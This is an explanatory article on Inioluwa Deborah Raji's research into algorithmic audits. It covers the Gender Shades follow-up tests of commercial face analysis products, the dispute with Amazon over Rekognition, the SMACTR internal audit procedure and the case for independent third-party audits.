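# Inioluwa Deborah Raji's work on internal and external algorithmic audits

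## What an algorithmic audit is, and what the follow-up to Gender Shades found (2018 to 2020)

Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a computer scientist who works on algorithmic audits, which check how an AI system behaves, or how its makers built it, against stated expectations, standards or claims. With several groups of co-authors, Raji has studied who should do the audits, what access auditors need, and whether companies change anything afterwards. In February 2019, Raji was in the last term of an engineering science degree at the University of Toronto and was writing a thesis on practical ways to hold companies accountable, according to the university's article *Study takes aim at biased AI facial-recognition technology* (2019). By 2022, Raji was at the University of California, Berkeley. Raji's papers on auditing start with tests of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

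### Kinds of audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as a comparison between what a product does and what someone has clearly said it should do. An audit is therefore narrower than a study of everything a system does to the people around it, and harm further downstream can fall outside its scope. The auditee is the company or body whose system is being audited.

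Audits are conventionally divided into three types by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, as many corporate AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, someone who has a contract with the company, or their agent, examines the product. For example, a public agency that buys face recognition software may have to test it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent party examines the product, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

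Audits also differ in the auditor's ties to the auditee. An audit is internal if the auditee employs or contracts the people who carry it out, and external if they have neither tie. The two classifications do not always match. A consultancy that a company hires to examine its software may call the result a third-party audit, but it may not count as external because the company paid for it. Raji and colleagues add that, by the usual convention, academics, journalists and non-profit groups who test a system uninvited do not perform audits, although they have exposed many of the known faults. Researchers in the field still call such tests audits.

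Outsiders of that kind normally have only black-box access, meaning that they can choose which inputs to send to a system and see its outputs. They cannot inspect the training data or the design decisions.

### The audit of 2017 and its release

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ (a brand of the Chinese company Megvii) labeled photographed faces as male or female. Existing test sets could not show how well such products worked for everyone. In IJB-A, a set of faces that the US government released in 2015, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on most of those women and still score well overall.

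Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations were towards opposite ends of the skin colour range. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

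In April and May 2017 the three products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces correctly. But they mislabelled between 20.8% (Microsoft) and 34.7% (IBM) of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 47% for some skin types, on a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

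Photo quality could also have explained the pattern, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South African members alone, whose photos had comparable resolution and consistent pose and lighting, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on photos of darker-skinned women.

The auditors needed no cooperation from the companies. They used each product through its application programming interface (API), which lets a paying developer's software send in images and receive labels. Raji and Buolamwini later named this a "carrier puppet" design, in which the auditor poses as a developer whose own application would pass any bias in the product on to its users. The method was that of an external audit, although Gebru worked for a company that owned one of the products.

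Raji and Buolamwini compare the release of the results to practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the vendor privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. On 19 December 2017 the three companies received the paper with all company names removed. *The New York Times* reported the results with the companies named on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru's paper was presented at an academic conference on 24 February. Buolamwini published IBM's own updated figures alongside the study. Raji and Buolamwini say the audit worked partly because it named several competitors at once, so each company knew that its rivals were reading the same table.

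### The tests of August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined whether the publicity had changed the products. On 21 August 2018 they ran the same benchmark through the three original APIs and two new ones, from Amazon and Kairos. They added Amazon after the news that it was promoting its face product, Rekognition, to police forces, and Kairos, a small face recognition company, because its chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

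The measure was simple. For a subgroup S,

error(S) = faces in S with the wrong gender label ÷ faces in S that the product detected.

Both numbers exclude faces that the product failed to detect. Because these failures never count as errors, this rule makes a product look better than it should if it misses darker faces more often than lighter ones. The error gap is the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup error rates.

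| Product | Darker female error, May 2017 | Darker female error, Aug 2018 | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, Aug 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | about 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.37% | no test | 31.37 |
| Kairos | no test | 22.50% | no test | 22.50 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and so are the "reductions" of 17.7% to 30.4% that Raji and Buolamwini report for darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate for this group fell by 17.7 points, or about half, while Microsoft's fell by a similar 19.3 points, or more than nine tenths. The benchmark includes roughly 270 darker-skinned women. Amazon's product mislabelled about 85 of them, IBM's about 46 and Microsoft's about 4.

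Overall error also fell, by 5.72 to 8.3 points at the three companies, so in this case improving a product for some people did not require making it worse for others. All five products still had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

These error rates also depend on the confidence threshold. IBM ran its own replica of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. The classifier gives each label a confidence score. The auditors counted the higher-scoring label however low its score was, while IBM counted only predictions above 99% confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product mislabels 17 women out of 100, and that a strict threshold discards 40 predictions, 15 of them wrong. That leaves 2 errors in 60, or 3.3%. The product is the same, but 40 women now get no answer. In the 2017 data, IBM's scores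 were near 1 for lighter faces but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a 99% threshold would discard a disproportionate share of the predictions for darker-skinned women. Both error rates can be correct, and which one matters depends on whether customers apply the threshold.

### Did the publicity cause the improvement?

All three companies in the original audit released new versions within seven months, and each version improved most for the subgroup the audit had singled out. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had revised and expanded its training data across skin tones, genders and ages. This is decent evidence that the audit influenced at least those two companies, though it is much harder to say how much of the change it explains.

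The comparison group is a problem because nobody had run Amazon's or Kairos's product on the benchmark in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen by about as many points as IBM's did, without an audit to prompt it. The August 2018 figures do show that Amazon and Kairos were then performing about as well overall as the audited companies had a year earlier. Their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%, compared with 6.3% to 12.1% for the audited companies in 2017.

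The auditors also did not assign companies to the two groups at random. They chose Kairos because it had taken notice of the first audit, which makes it an especially odd control. Kairos announced an update in October 2018 and Amazon announced one in November, so a test a few months later might have found a smaller contrast between the groups.

Reusing the benchmark also limits what the results can show, because a company that knows the test can tune its product to it. Raji and Buolamwini state that they had not shared the image set with anyone by August 2018, but the portraits came from public websites, and the 2018 paper explained how to assemble them and pointed readers to a download site on its first page. IBM had built a replica. The August results alone cannot show whether a product had improved on darker-skinned women in general or only on the parliamentarians in the benchmark. Raji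 and Buolamwini called for tests on a separate balanced set of faces, and Raji helped to build one the following year.

### The dispute with Amazon

Raji and Buolamwini released their paper on 24 January 2019, and Amazon attacked it almost at once. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the work misleading in a company blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

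Wood's main complaint was that the auditors had tested face analysis instead of face recognition. Face analysis assigns general attributes such as gender or a smile, whereas face recognition matches one image of a person to another, and police use recognition to look for suspects. Wood maintained that the two rely on completely different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same argument, mostly against newspaper coverage, and added that nobody had shown that police use gender classification at all.

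Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs to be checked for bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search. In April about two dozen AI researchers, including Gebru and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, joined in with an open letter. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reported that they rejected the claim that face analysis and face recognition are completely different technologies, since developers can train face analysis models on face recognition data. They also argued that bias in one is a reason to worry about the other.

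Wood was right on the narrow point. An error rate of 31% in guessing gender does not mean that 31% of police matches are false, and Raji and Buolamwini also warn against carrying results from one task to another. But the wider worry proved well founded. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms, a majority of the industry. When the algorithms had to decide whether two photos showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm, and African American women often had the highest rates. Raji and colleagues write in *Outsider Oversight* that NIST's regular vendor tests had not measured such demographic differences until that year.

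Wood also objected that the auditors had not stated their confidence threshold, when Amazon told police to use 99%. ITIF made the same objection and cited IBM's 3.46%, but wrongly compared that figure with the original study; the 16.97% came from the follow-up. The first audit had ignored confidence because only IBM's API returned a confidence score in 2017. Buolamwini replied that a system can be confident and wrong, and that customers often leave the default settings alone. A Rekognition customer, a sheriff's office in Washington County, soon supported her point about default settings. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes the office as saying, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

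The complaint that the audit tested an outdated version is stronger. Amazon had updated Rekognition between the test and the publication. In *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018), AWS promised detection of 40% more faces in difficult images and half as many false detections, but neither figure measures gender classification by subgroup. Buolamwini pointed out that older versions can stay in use and asked how many customers had switched. Still, a black-box audit describes one version of a system on one day, and the press coverage in January 2019 did not always make that clear.

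Finally, Wood cited Amazon's own test of the new version, which found no significant difference in accuracy. The test used more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Wood also wrote that Amazon could not reproduce the auditors' results and that the auditors had not taken up its offers to collaborate. But his post gives no error rate for any subgroup, and Buolamwini objected, according to Biometric Update, that Amazon had disclosed too little about its images for anyone to judge the claim.

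The debate soon moved from error rates to police use. The signatories of the April letter asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, and in May Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police use. In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law was in place. The audits probably contributed to these decisions, since activists, shareholders and legislators had cited Gender Shades in the years before, but the timing suggests that the protests had more influence.

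### What a good result proves

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the ethics of audits, introduced the separate set of faces, a benchmark called CelebSET. The team, which again included Buolamwini, built it from photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups, with 20 images per person. In October 2019 they used it to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. They tested age, names, smiles and face detection as well as gender.

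On gender, the task in the earlier audits, Microsoft's error gap was 0.25 points and Amazon's was 0.50. With 400 images per subgroup, those gaps amount to one or two photographs. Clarifai's gap was 19.10 points. These results are some evidence against the charge that Microsoft had merely tuned its product to the photographs of parliamentarians. They also show that Amazon, like Microsoft, did well on gender after an audit had named it. The test is imperfect because the photographs come from a public collection that companies could have used for training.

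On age, where a guess within eight years counted as correct, the gap was 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon. Both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may push companies to repair only the task that the auditors measured. The numbers can be read in other ways. All three products did worst on age overall, which left more room for a gap, and the subgroups differ in average age, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men. Clarifai, which had not been audited, had a smaller age gap of 11.21 points. Still, the 29-point gaps make it hard to believe that the companies fixed a general weakness with darker faces after the audits, because such a fix should have improved age estimates too.

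The paper's main conclusion is that people can properly use an audit to stall or halt a deployment but never, by itself, to justify one. Several bills before the US Congress, and the memos that went with them, had treated good audit results as a condition for accrediting face recognition or for deciding on a moratorium. A bad benchmark result is evidence of a real fault, whatever else the product does well, but a good result rules out that fault only for the groups and task tested, at that date. It doesn't cover groups missing from the benchmark (CelebSET has no children, and its labels have no place for people who are neither male nor female) or how the company built the product. For example, IBM responded to criticism of its data by producing a collection of face images called Diversity in Faces. An audit of error rates would not reveal that IBM took the pictures from the photo site Flickr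 without the consent of the people in them.

Some tasks may be harmful even when the software performs them well. Raji and colleagues give the example of gender classification, which excludes transgender and non-binary people however accurate it is on its own terms. An audit that spurs companies to perform such a task better can help normalize it. As an example, *Outsider Oversight* cites Clearview AI, a face recognition company facing legal challenges over how it had gathered its photographs, which advertised 100% accuracy across all demographic groups according to a civil liberties group's test method.

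The audits also made later audits harder. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition features from its public API, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after being tested in 2018. Raji and colleagues read both moves as signs that the audits had made companies wary, though the evidence for this is mainly the timing. They welcome the fact that fewer developers would build on a flawed product. But corporate customers might still be using these systems, and an outsider with black-box access can only test what a company is willing to sell.

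## SMACTR: a procedure for auditing AI inside the company that builds it (2020)

Auditors tested face analysis products after companies had begun selling them, and saw only the outputs. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, treat both as general limits of external audits. By the time outsiders can test a system, it may already have harmed people, and companies often guard their training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Employees can see the data, the design decisions and the early drafts while the company can still change the product or drop it. Raji and colleagues therefore set out a procedure for internal audits, which check before launch whether a system and its development process meet the company's declared ethical standards. They describe such an audit as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and want it to slow development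 where a mistake could do serious harm.

Raji was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. All eight co-authors worked at Google, including Gebru, who had moved there from Microsoft, and Margaret Mitchell. The group knew from experience how a large company develops products. But none of the systems in the paper is a Google product, and the paper does not report that Google used the procedure.

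### Tools from older industries

Much of the procedure comes from industries where a failure can kill people or ruin investors. Aircraft makers use checklists to make designers think about known failures, but Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions because people can tick them without thinking. Aerospace engineers also practise traceability, which lets them follow each requirement back to its source and forward into the design. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways a design could fail, work out the consequences and rank the failures for action. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet applied FMEA to the ethical risks of AI products in large-scale use.

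Raji and her co-authors take the design history file from the medical device industry. US federal law requires device makers to follow documented design procedures, and the file holds the evidence that they did, including records of design inputs, reviews, tests and changes. The amount of control required depends on the device's intended use, so a brain implant needs far more than a tongue depressor. Similarly, the risks of an image classifier depend on whether it is used to detect cats or tumours.

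The model for auditors' access comes from finance. Internal auditors at a bank or large company can normally see any record and question any employee.

The methods of aircraft and device makers fit AI development imperfectly, because those companies write down their requirements first and document each step, while AI teams work in quick cycles and may never have written the documents an auditor needs.

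### The five stages

SMACTR stands for the stages of the audit, which are Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An artifact is a document the audit produces or gathers. Raji and colleagues fix the stages in advance partly because surveys of tax compliance suggest that companies respect an audit more when the auditors follow a set method.

They illustrate the procedure with Company X, an invented consultancy that builds custom AI systems and has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One of its two clients wants a child abuse screening tool, similar to real systems that researchers and journalists had studied. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

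**Scoping** settles what the system is for and which principles apply to it. The product team supplies a requirements document and confirms the principles. The auditors write an ethical review of who the system could affect and how, and a social impact assessment, which covers effects on people's health, rights and communities and how severe they could be. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, since developers may not notice their own assumptions. The auditors foresee little harm from the photo booth beyond annoyed or excluded customers, but they foresee that the screening tool could lead to the death of a child or the separation of a family.

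In the **Mapping** stage, the auditors find out who built what and how the parts fit together. They map the people involved, interview the developers and review the existing design records. The interviews should reveal value judgements that the team's metrics don't show, such as whether false alarms matter more than missed cases. The FMEA also starts here, drawing on what designers, engineers and managers already know about similar systems. A false alarm from the screening tool could break up a family that might have recovered, and many false alarms would overwhelm the staff. A missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could fail for autistic people, or for people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

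**Artifact Collection** consists mostly of gathering documents. The auditors write a checklist of the documents that should exist, and the product team should supply them. Two of these, model cards and datasheets, were recent inventions by groups that included some of the same authors. A model card describes how developers built a model, its intended use and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet answers questions about a dataset, such as how the developers collected the data and whether anyone reviewed the ethics. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or make the product team do so afterwards.

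The photo booth's model card warns that someone could mistake a smile for real happiness. Its datasheet covers CelebA, a public set of about 200,000 face images, in which 58.1% of the faces are female and 77.8% belong to people aged 45 or under. Raji and colleagues print the skin colour figures the wrong way round. The source they cite, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 85.8% lighter and 14.2% darker. An auditor who trusted the reversed figures would have asked for more photographs of lighter-skinned people, so an error in one document can mislead the later stages of the audit. Raji and colleagues don't fill in a model card or datasheet for the screening tool, whose data would concern children.

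In the **Testing** stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures ranked highest in the FMEA. They might test the smile detector with images designed to confuse it. For the screening tool, they would run a range of profiles and check whether the model had learned biased associations with race or social class. Both systems also raise privacy concerns, because the screening tool uses data about children and the smile detector uses faces.

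The auditors record the test results and draw up an ethical risk analysis chart. They estimate the likelihood of each failure from the tests and its severity from the earlier assessments and interviews, and combine the two into a priority of low, mid or high. One row for each client might look like this:

| Client | Failure | Likelihood | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo booth | Camera ignores some people's smiles | High | Low | Mid |
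| Screening tool | Tool misses a child in danger | Mid | High | High |

The ratings in the table are illustrative, because Raji and colleagues describe these failures without rating them. They give top priority to failures that are both likely and dangerous, but give no rule for mixed cases, such as a failure that is very rare but fatal.

During **Reflection**, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage. They update the risk analysis and, with the engineers, write a plan to fix or reduce the problems. An algorithmic design history file, modelled on the medical one, collects the documents from the whole process so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The auditors then write a summary report.

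Company X could approve the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces, leaving the smile trigger off until the customer agrees to it on screen, and explaining how the booth stores face data. The company may delay or cancel the screening tool, because it would have to look further into the ethics of the project and whether its team could make the fixes.

### Decisions the procedure leaves to the company

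SMACTR auditors check a system against the company's own list of principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called such lists vague and toothless, but argue that they can guide an audit until firmer common standards exist. The weakness is that a company whose principles leave out fairness cannot fail the audit for being unfair. The social impact assessment helps somewhat, since it covers harms to people whether or not a principle mentions them, but the final comparison is still with the principles.

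SMACTR also has no pass mark. Raji and colleagues ask how close a classifier's error rates for different groups must be before the company can launch it, but they leave the question open. They suggest that people working on AI ethics could develop something similar to the level of tolerable risk that safety engineers usually define. Until that happens, two honest audit teams could look at the same error gap and give opposite advice.

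The procedure also starts after someone has decided that a system needs an audit. Raji and colleagues call that decision equally important but treat it as a separate subject. A company could therefore follow every step for its photo booths and never examine its screening tools. The auditors also cannot veto a launch. Their findings inform the company's leaders, who can overrule them.

Because the two cases are invented, their outcomes show only what Raji and her coauthors hoped an audit would achieve. The cases don't test whether real engineers would hand over documents, and nobody compared how many problems SMACTR and an ordinary product review would catch. The doubts about the screening tool come mostly from the first two stages, and a careful reader of the client's request might have raised them without an audit.

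Internal auditors, the paper concedes, "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit".

Raji and colleagues advise auditors to watch for their own biases so that the audit does not become reputation management, but this advice does not protect auditors, who are employees and can lose their jobs. Gebru and Mitchell had lost theirs at Google by early 2021, though in a dispute over research rather than an audit.

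Raji and colleagues also point out that in the older industries internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. This seems the most serious limit. The law requires a device maker to keep a design history file, but Company X keeps one by choice, and no outsider has a right to read it. Raji and colleagues hope internal audits will produce documents that external auditors can use, but that depends on the company releasing them.

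### Uses of SMACTR since 2020

The clearest practical use of SMACTR has been in medicine. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) keeps the five stages but changes what happens in them. It starts from the system's intended use and intended effect on patients rather than from a company's principles, on the grounds that medical AI projects already share the aim of better health care. It is written for hospitals as well as developers. A hospital usually cannot retrain a product, but it can add human checks, avoid using the product for certain patients or stop using it altogether. A hospital that examines software it has bought is carrying out a second-party audit, whereas Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR for internal audits.

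Lauren Oakden-Rayner of the University of Adelaide, a joint senior author, carried out the example audit on a system that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Its overall error rate was 2.5%. A review of individual errors found too many patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, so a further round of labelling identified all such cases in the data. The error rate among them was 50%. The system had also missed some extremely obvious fractures. As in Gender Shades, a good overall figure hid poor performance on one group.

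The audit included an FMEA that scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and a 1 meant at most once in six months. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score only ranks risks and does not measure safety. For example, if an auditor multiplies the two scores, as many users of FMEA do, a rare failure that could kill someone (4 × 1) gets the same score as a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4).

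Liu and colleagues also partly address the missing pass mark. Hospitals and developers can agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, though they still have to choose that level themselves, and withdraw the system at once if it falls below it.

This audit is better evidence than an invented photo booth because it found a specific fault in a working system and recommended further monitoring and, if the fault was confirmed, excluding patients with deformed bones from the intended use. But it is one audit, by one of the people who designed the method. Liu and colleagues caution that results for small subgroups need confirmation in larger samples, and that handling some patients differently could leave them with worse care.

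Hospitals do not seem to have taken up the method widely. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, describe both SMACTR and its medical version as existing frameworks, but the 16 radiologists they interviewed in Europe and the United States mostly relied on a simpler method, in which staff compared the AI's results on past cases with the radiologist's report by hand. The interviewees lacked time, money and practical guidelines, and most of their AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. The sample is small, and the interviewer already knew nine of the participants, so the study gives only a rough picture.

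Published audits that follow all five original stages are hard to find, but companies need not publish internal audits, so there may be unpublished ones. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), which compares frameworks for checking AI systems, credits SMACTR with a repeatable workflow and clearly defined stages, roles and documents, but concludes that no existing framework supports continuous checking of a system in operation. Gomez, Buick and colleagues wrote in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that the structure of internal assurance for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, had received comparatively little attention.

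Some of the best recent evidence for the premise of SMACTR comes from an external audit, Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). The social network X has voluntarily published much of the code that selects posts for its users, about 615,000 lines of it. Bekavac and Mayer traced the code backwards from the user's timeline and found 13 points where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. They liken this inventory to what the Mapping and Artifact Collection stages would yield if auditors could not speak to engineers or see undisclosed settings. For instance, the code reduces the weight of posts from accounts a user does not follow, with a default factor of 0.75. X may use a different number in the live system, which an internal auditor could learn by asking an engineer.

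## The case for independent third-party audits (2021 to 2024)

Gebru and Mitchell, who co-wrote the SMACTR paper, had led Google's Ethical AI team together. Late in 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru replied with conditions and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. Google ended her employment at once. Gebru says she was fired, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and had arrived for internal review only a day before its deadline. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems.

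In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues cite the dismissals as a sign that employees cannot examine a company honestly when their findings threaten its plans. The paper does not give Google's account. The dismissals are only indirect evidence about audits, but they show how an employer can obstruct criticism from its own staff.

The conflict of interest remained even when a company hired outside experts. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors held interviews and reviewed the company's documents for one assessment, but did not independently test its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity itself and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report.

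Its competitor Pymetrics was more open. The auditors examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results. But Pymetrics paid for the work and helped frame the questions, and several of its employees co-authored the paper. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that many researchers signed an open letter criticising the company for marketing the work as a third-party audit. Both companies had contracted their auditors, so neither audit was external.

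### The 2021 proposal

Raji presented an alternative in November 2021 at a conference of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes the three parts of her plan. A national system would collect reports of harm caused by algorithms and help decide what to audit first. An audit oversight board would certify auditors, set their standards and oversee their work. Companies would have to give certified auditors access to data, and a regulator would arrange that access.

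Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could run much of this. It already had an incident database, a way to vet outside auditors, legal powers to obtain information from companies, and the means to enforce its decisions.

Raji conceded that the field had no professional code and no agreed standard for a thorough audit, but she wanted the plan in place quickly because people were already being harmed. This creates a practical problem because the board would have to certify auditors before anyone had agreed on what a competent audit involves.

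### Choosing what to audit

*Outsider Oversight* supplied the evidence for the plan. Raji and Peggy Xu wrote it with Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford Law School. It compares audit systems in fields such as finance, pollution control and health care, and examines five design choices: the target and scope of an audit, the auditor's independence, access, professional standards, and what happens after the audit. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences.

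Regulators with few auditors have to decide where to send them, and complaints can help. One study found that complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets to city hotlines, so an audit system that follows complaints could neglect the people it most needs to protect. Raji and colleagues recommend a national reporting system that corrects for differences in reporting rates and actively seeks out minority views.

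The problem may be worse for AI, because a rejected job applicant may not know that software read the application, whereas a nursing home resident can see a dirty room. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that companies rarely disclose their use of algorithms, and they treat disclosure as necessary for finding audit targets.

They also want auditors to ask narrow questions. "Is there bias?" is too vague to answer. An auditor can get further by asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination.

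### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The paper's strongest evidence concerns independence and comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an annual audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking all the required measurements, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

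The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the rechecks earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

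Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported nearly 85% of readings at these plants as within the legal limits, but only 56% of the rechecked readings were. Duflo and colleagues treat the difference, about 29 percentage points, as false reports of compliance. Under the reform, it fell by 81%, to about 5 points.

The false readings clustered just below the limit for particles in smoke. Auditors under the old system put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but rechecks put only 19% in that range and found 59% over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

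Plants under the reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

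Raji and colleagues oversimplify the trial when they describe it as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool of government-distributed money paid for them. The pool held money raised for the study, and payment was one of four changes that Duflo and colleagues introduced together. They state that they cannot separate the effects experimentally. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. A central fund for AI audits, without rechecks or bonuses, might achieve much less.

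Gujarat's old system also had safeguards that Raji and colleagues discuss for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and renewed their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. False reporting was still common, so certification and rotation are weak protection when the auditee picks and pays the auditor.

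AI audits involve the same conflict of interest, and Raji and colleagues cite similar findings about car inspections, credit ratings and supply chains. The remedy is harder to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit. It could also rerun a test on the same version of an AI product, but many possible harms have no agreed measure or limit, and honest testers can disagree, as IBM and Raji did over confidence thresholds. Gujarat's regulator could also punish offenders, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An accurate report on an AI system may change little if no authority can act on it.

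The evidence for making auditors rotate is mixed. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. But a study of financial audits found few benefits from replacing the partner in charge, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the two years after a change. Rotation also means losing the previous auditor's knowledge of the client, which may be a serious loss at a large online platform whose data systems take months to understand. Raji and colleagues leave the decision on rotation to an audit oversight board.

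Raji and colleagues model this board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had also earned consulting fees from the company. The AI board could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues also propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit.

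### Access and trade secrets

Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Every established audit system in their survey gives auditors some confidential information. But partial access can be misleading. A study of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory inspections found that the accounting firm had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

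Outside auditors of AI have often had to work without permission, and some have faced legal threats. New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertisements received a cease-and-desist order. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. Auditors who collect data from websites against the sites' terms of service also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. A federal court ruled that research into discrimination by algorithms does not violate the act, but a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that courts were divided and that the work still carried legal risk.

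Companies argue that wider access would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues answer that the oversight board could act as an intermediary, vetting auditors and limiting each one's access to what the audit requires. Auditors who sold a company's information or misused its data could lose their credentials. Raji and colleagues cite NIST's face recognition tests as an example to follow, because these use a purpose-built software interface so that companies do not have to disclose their models.

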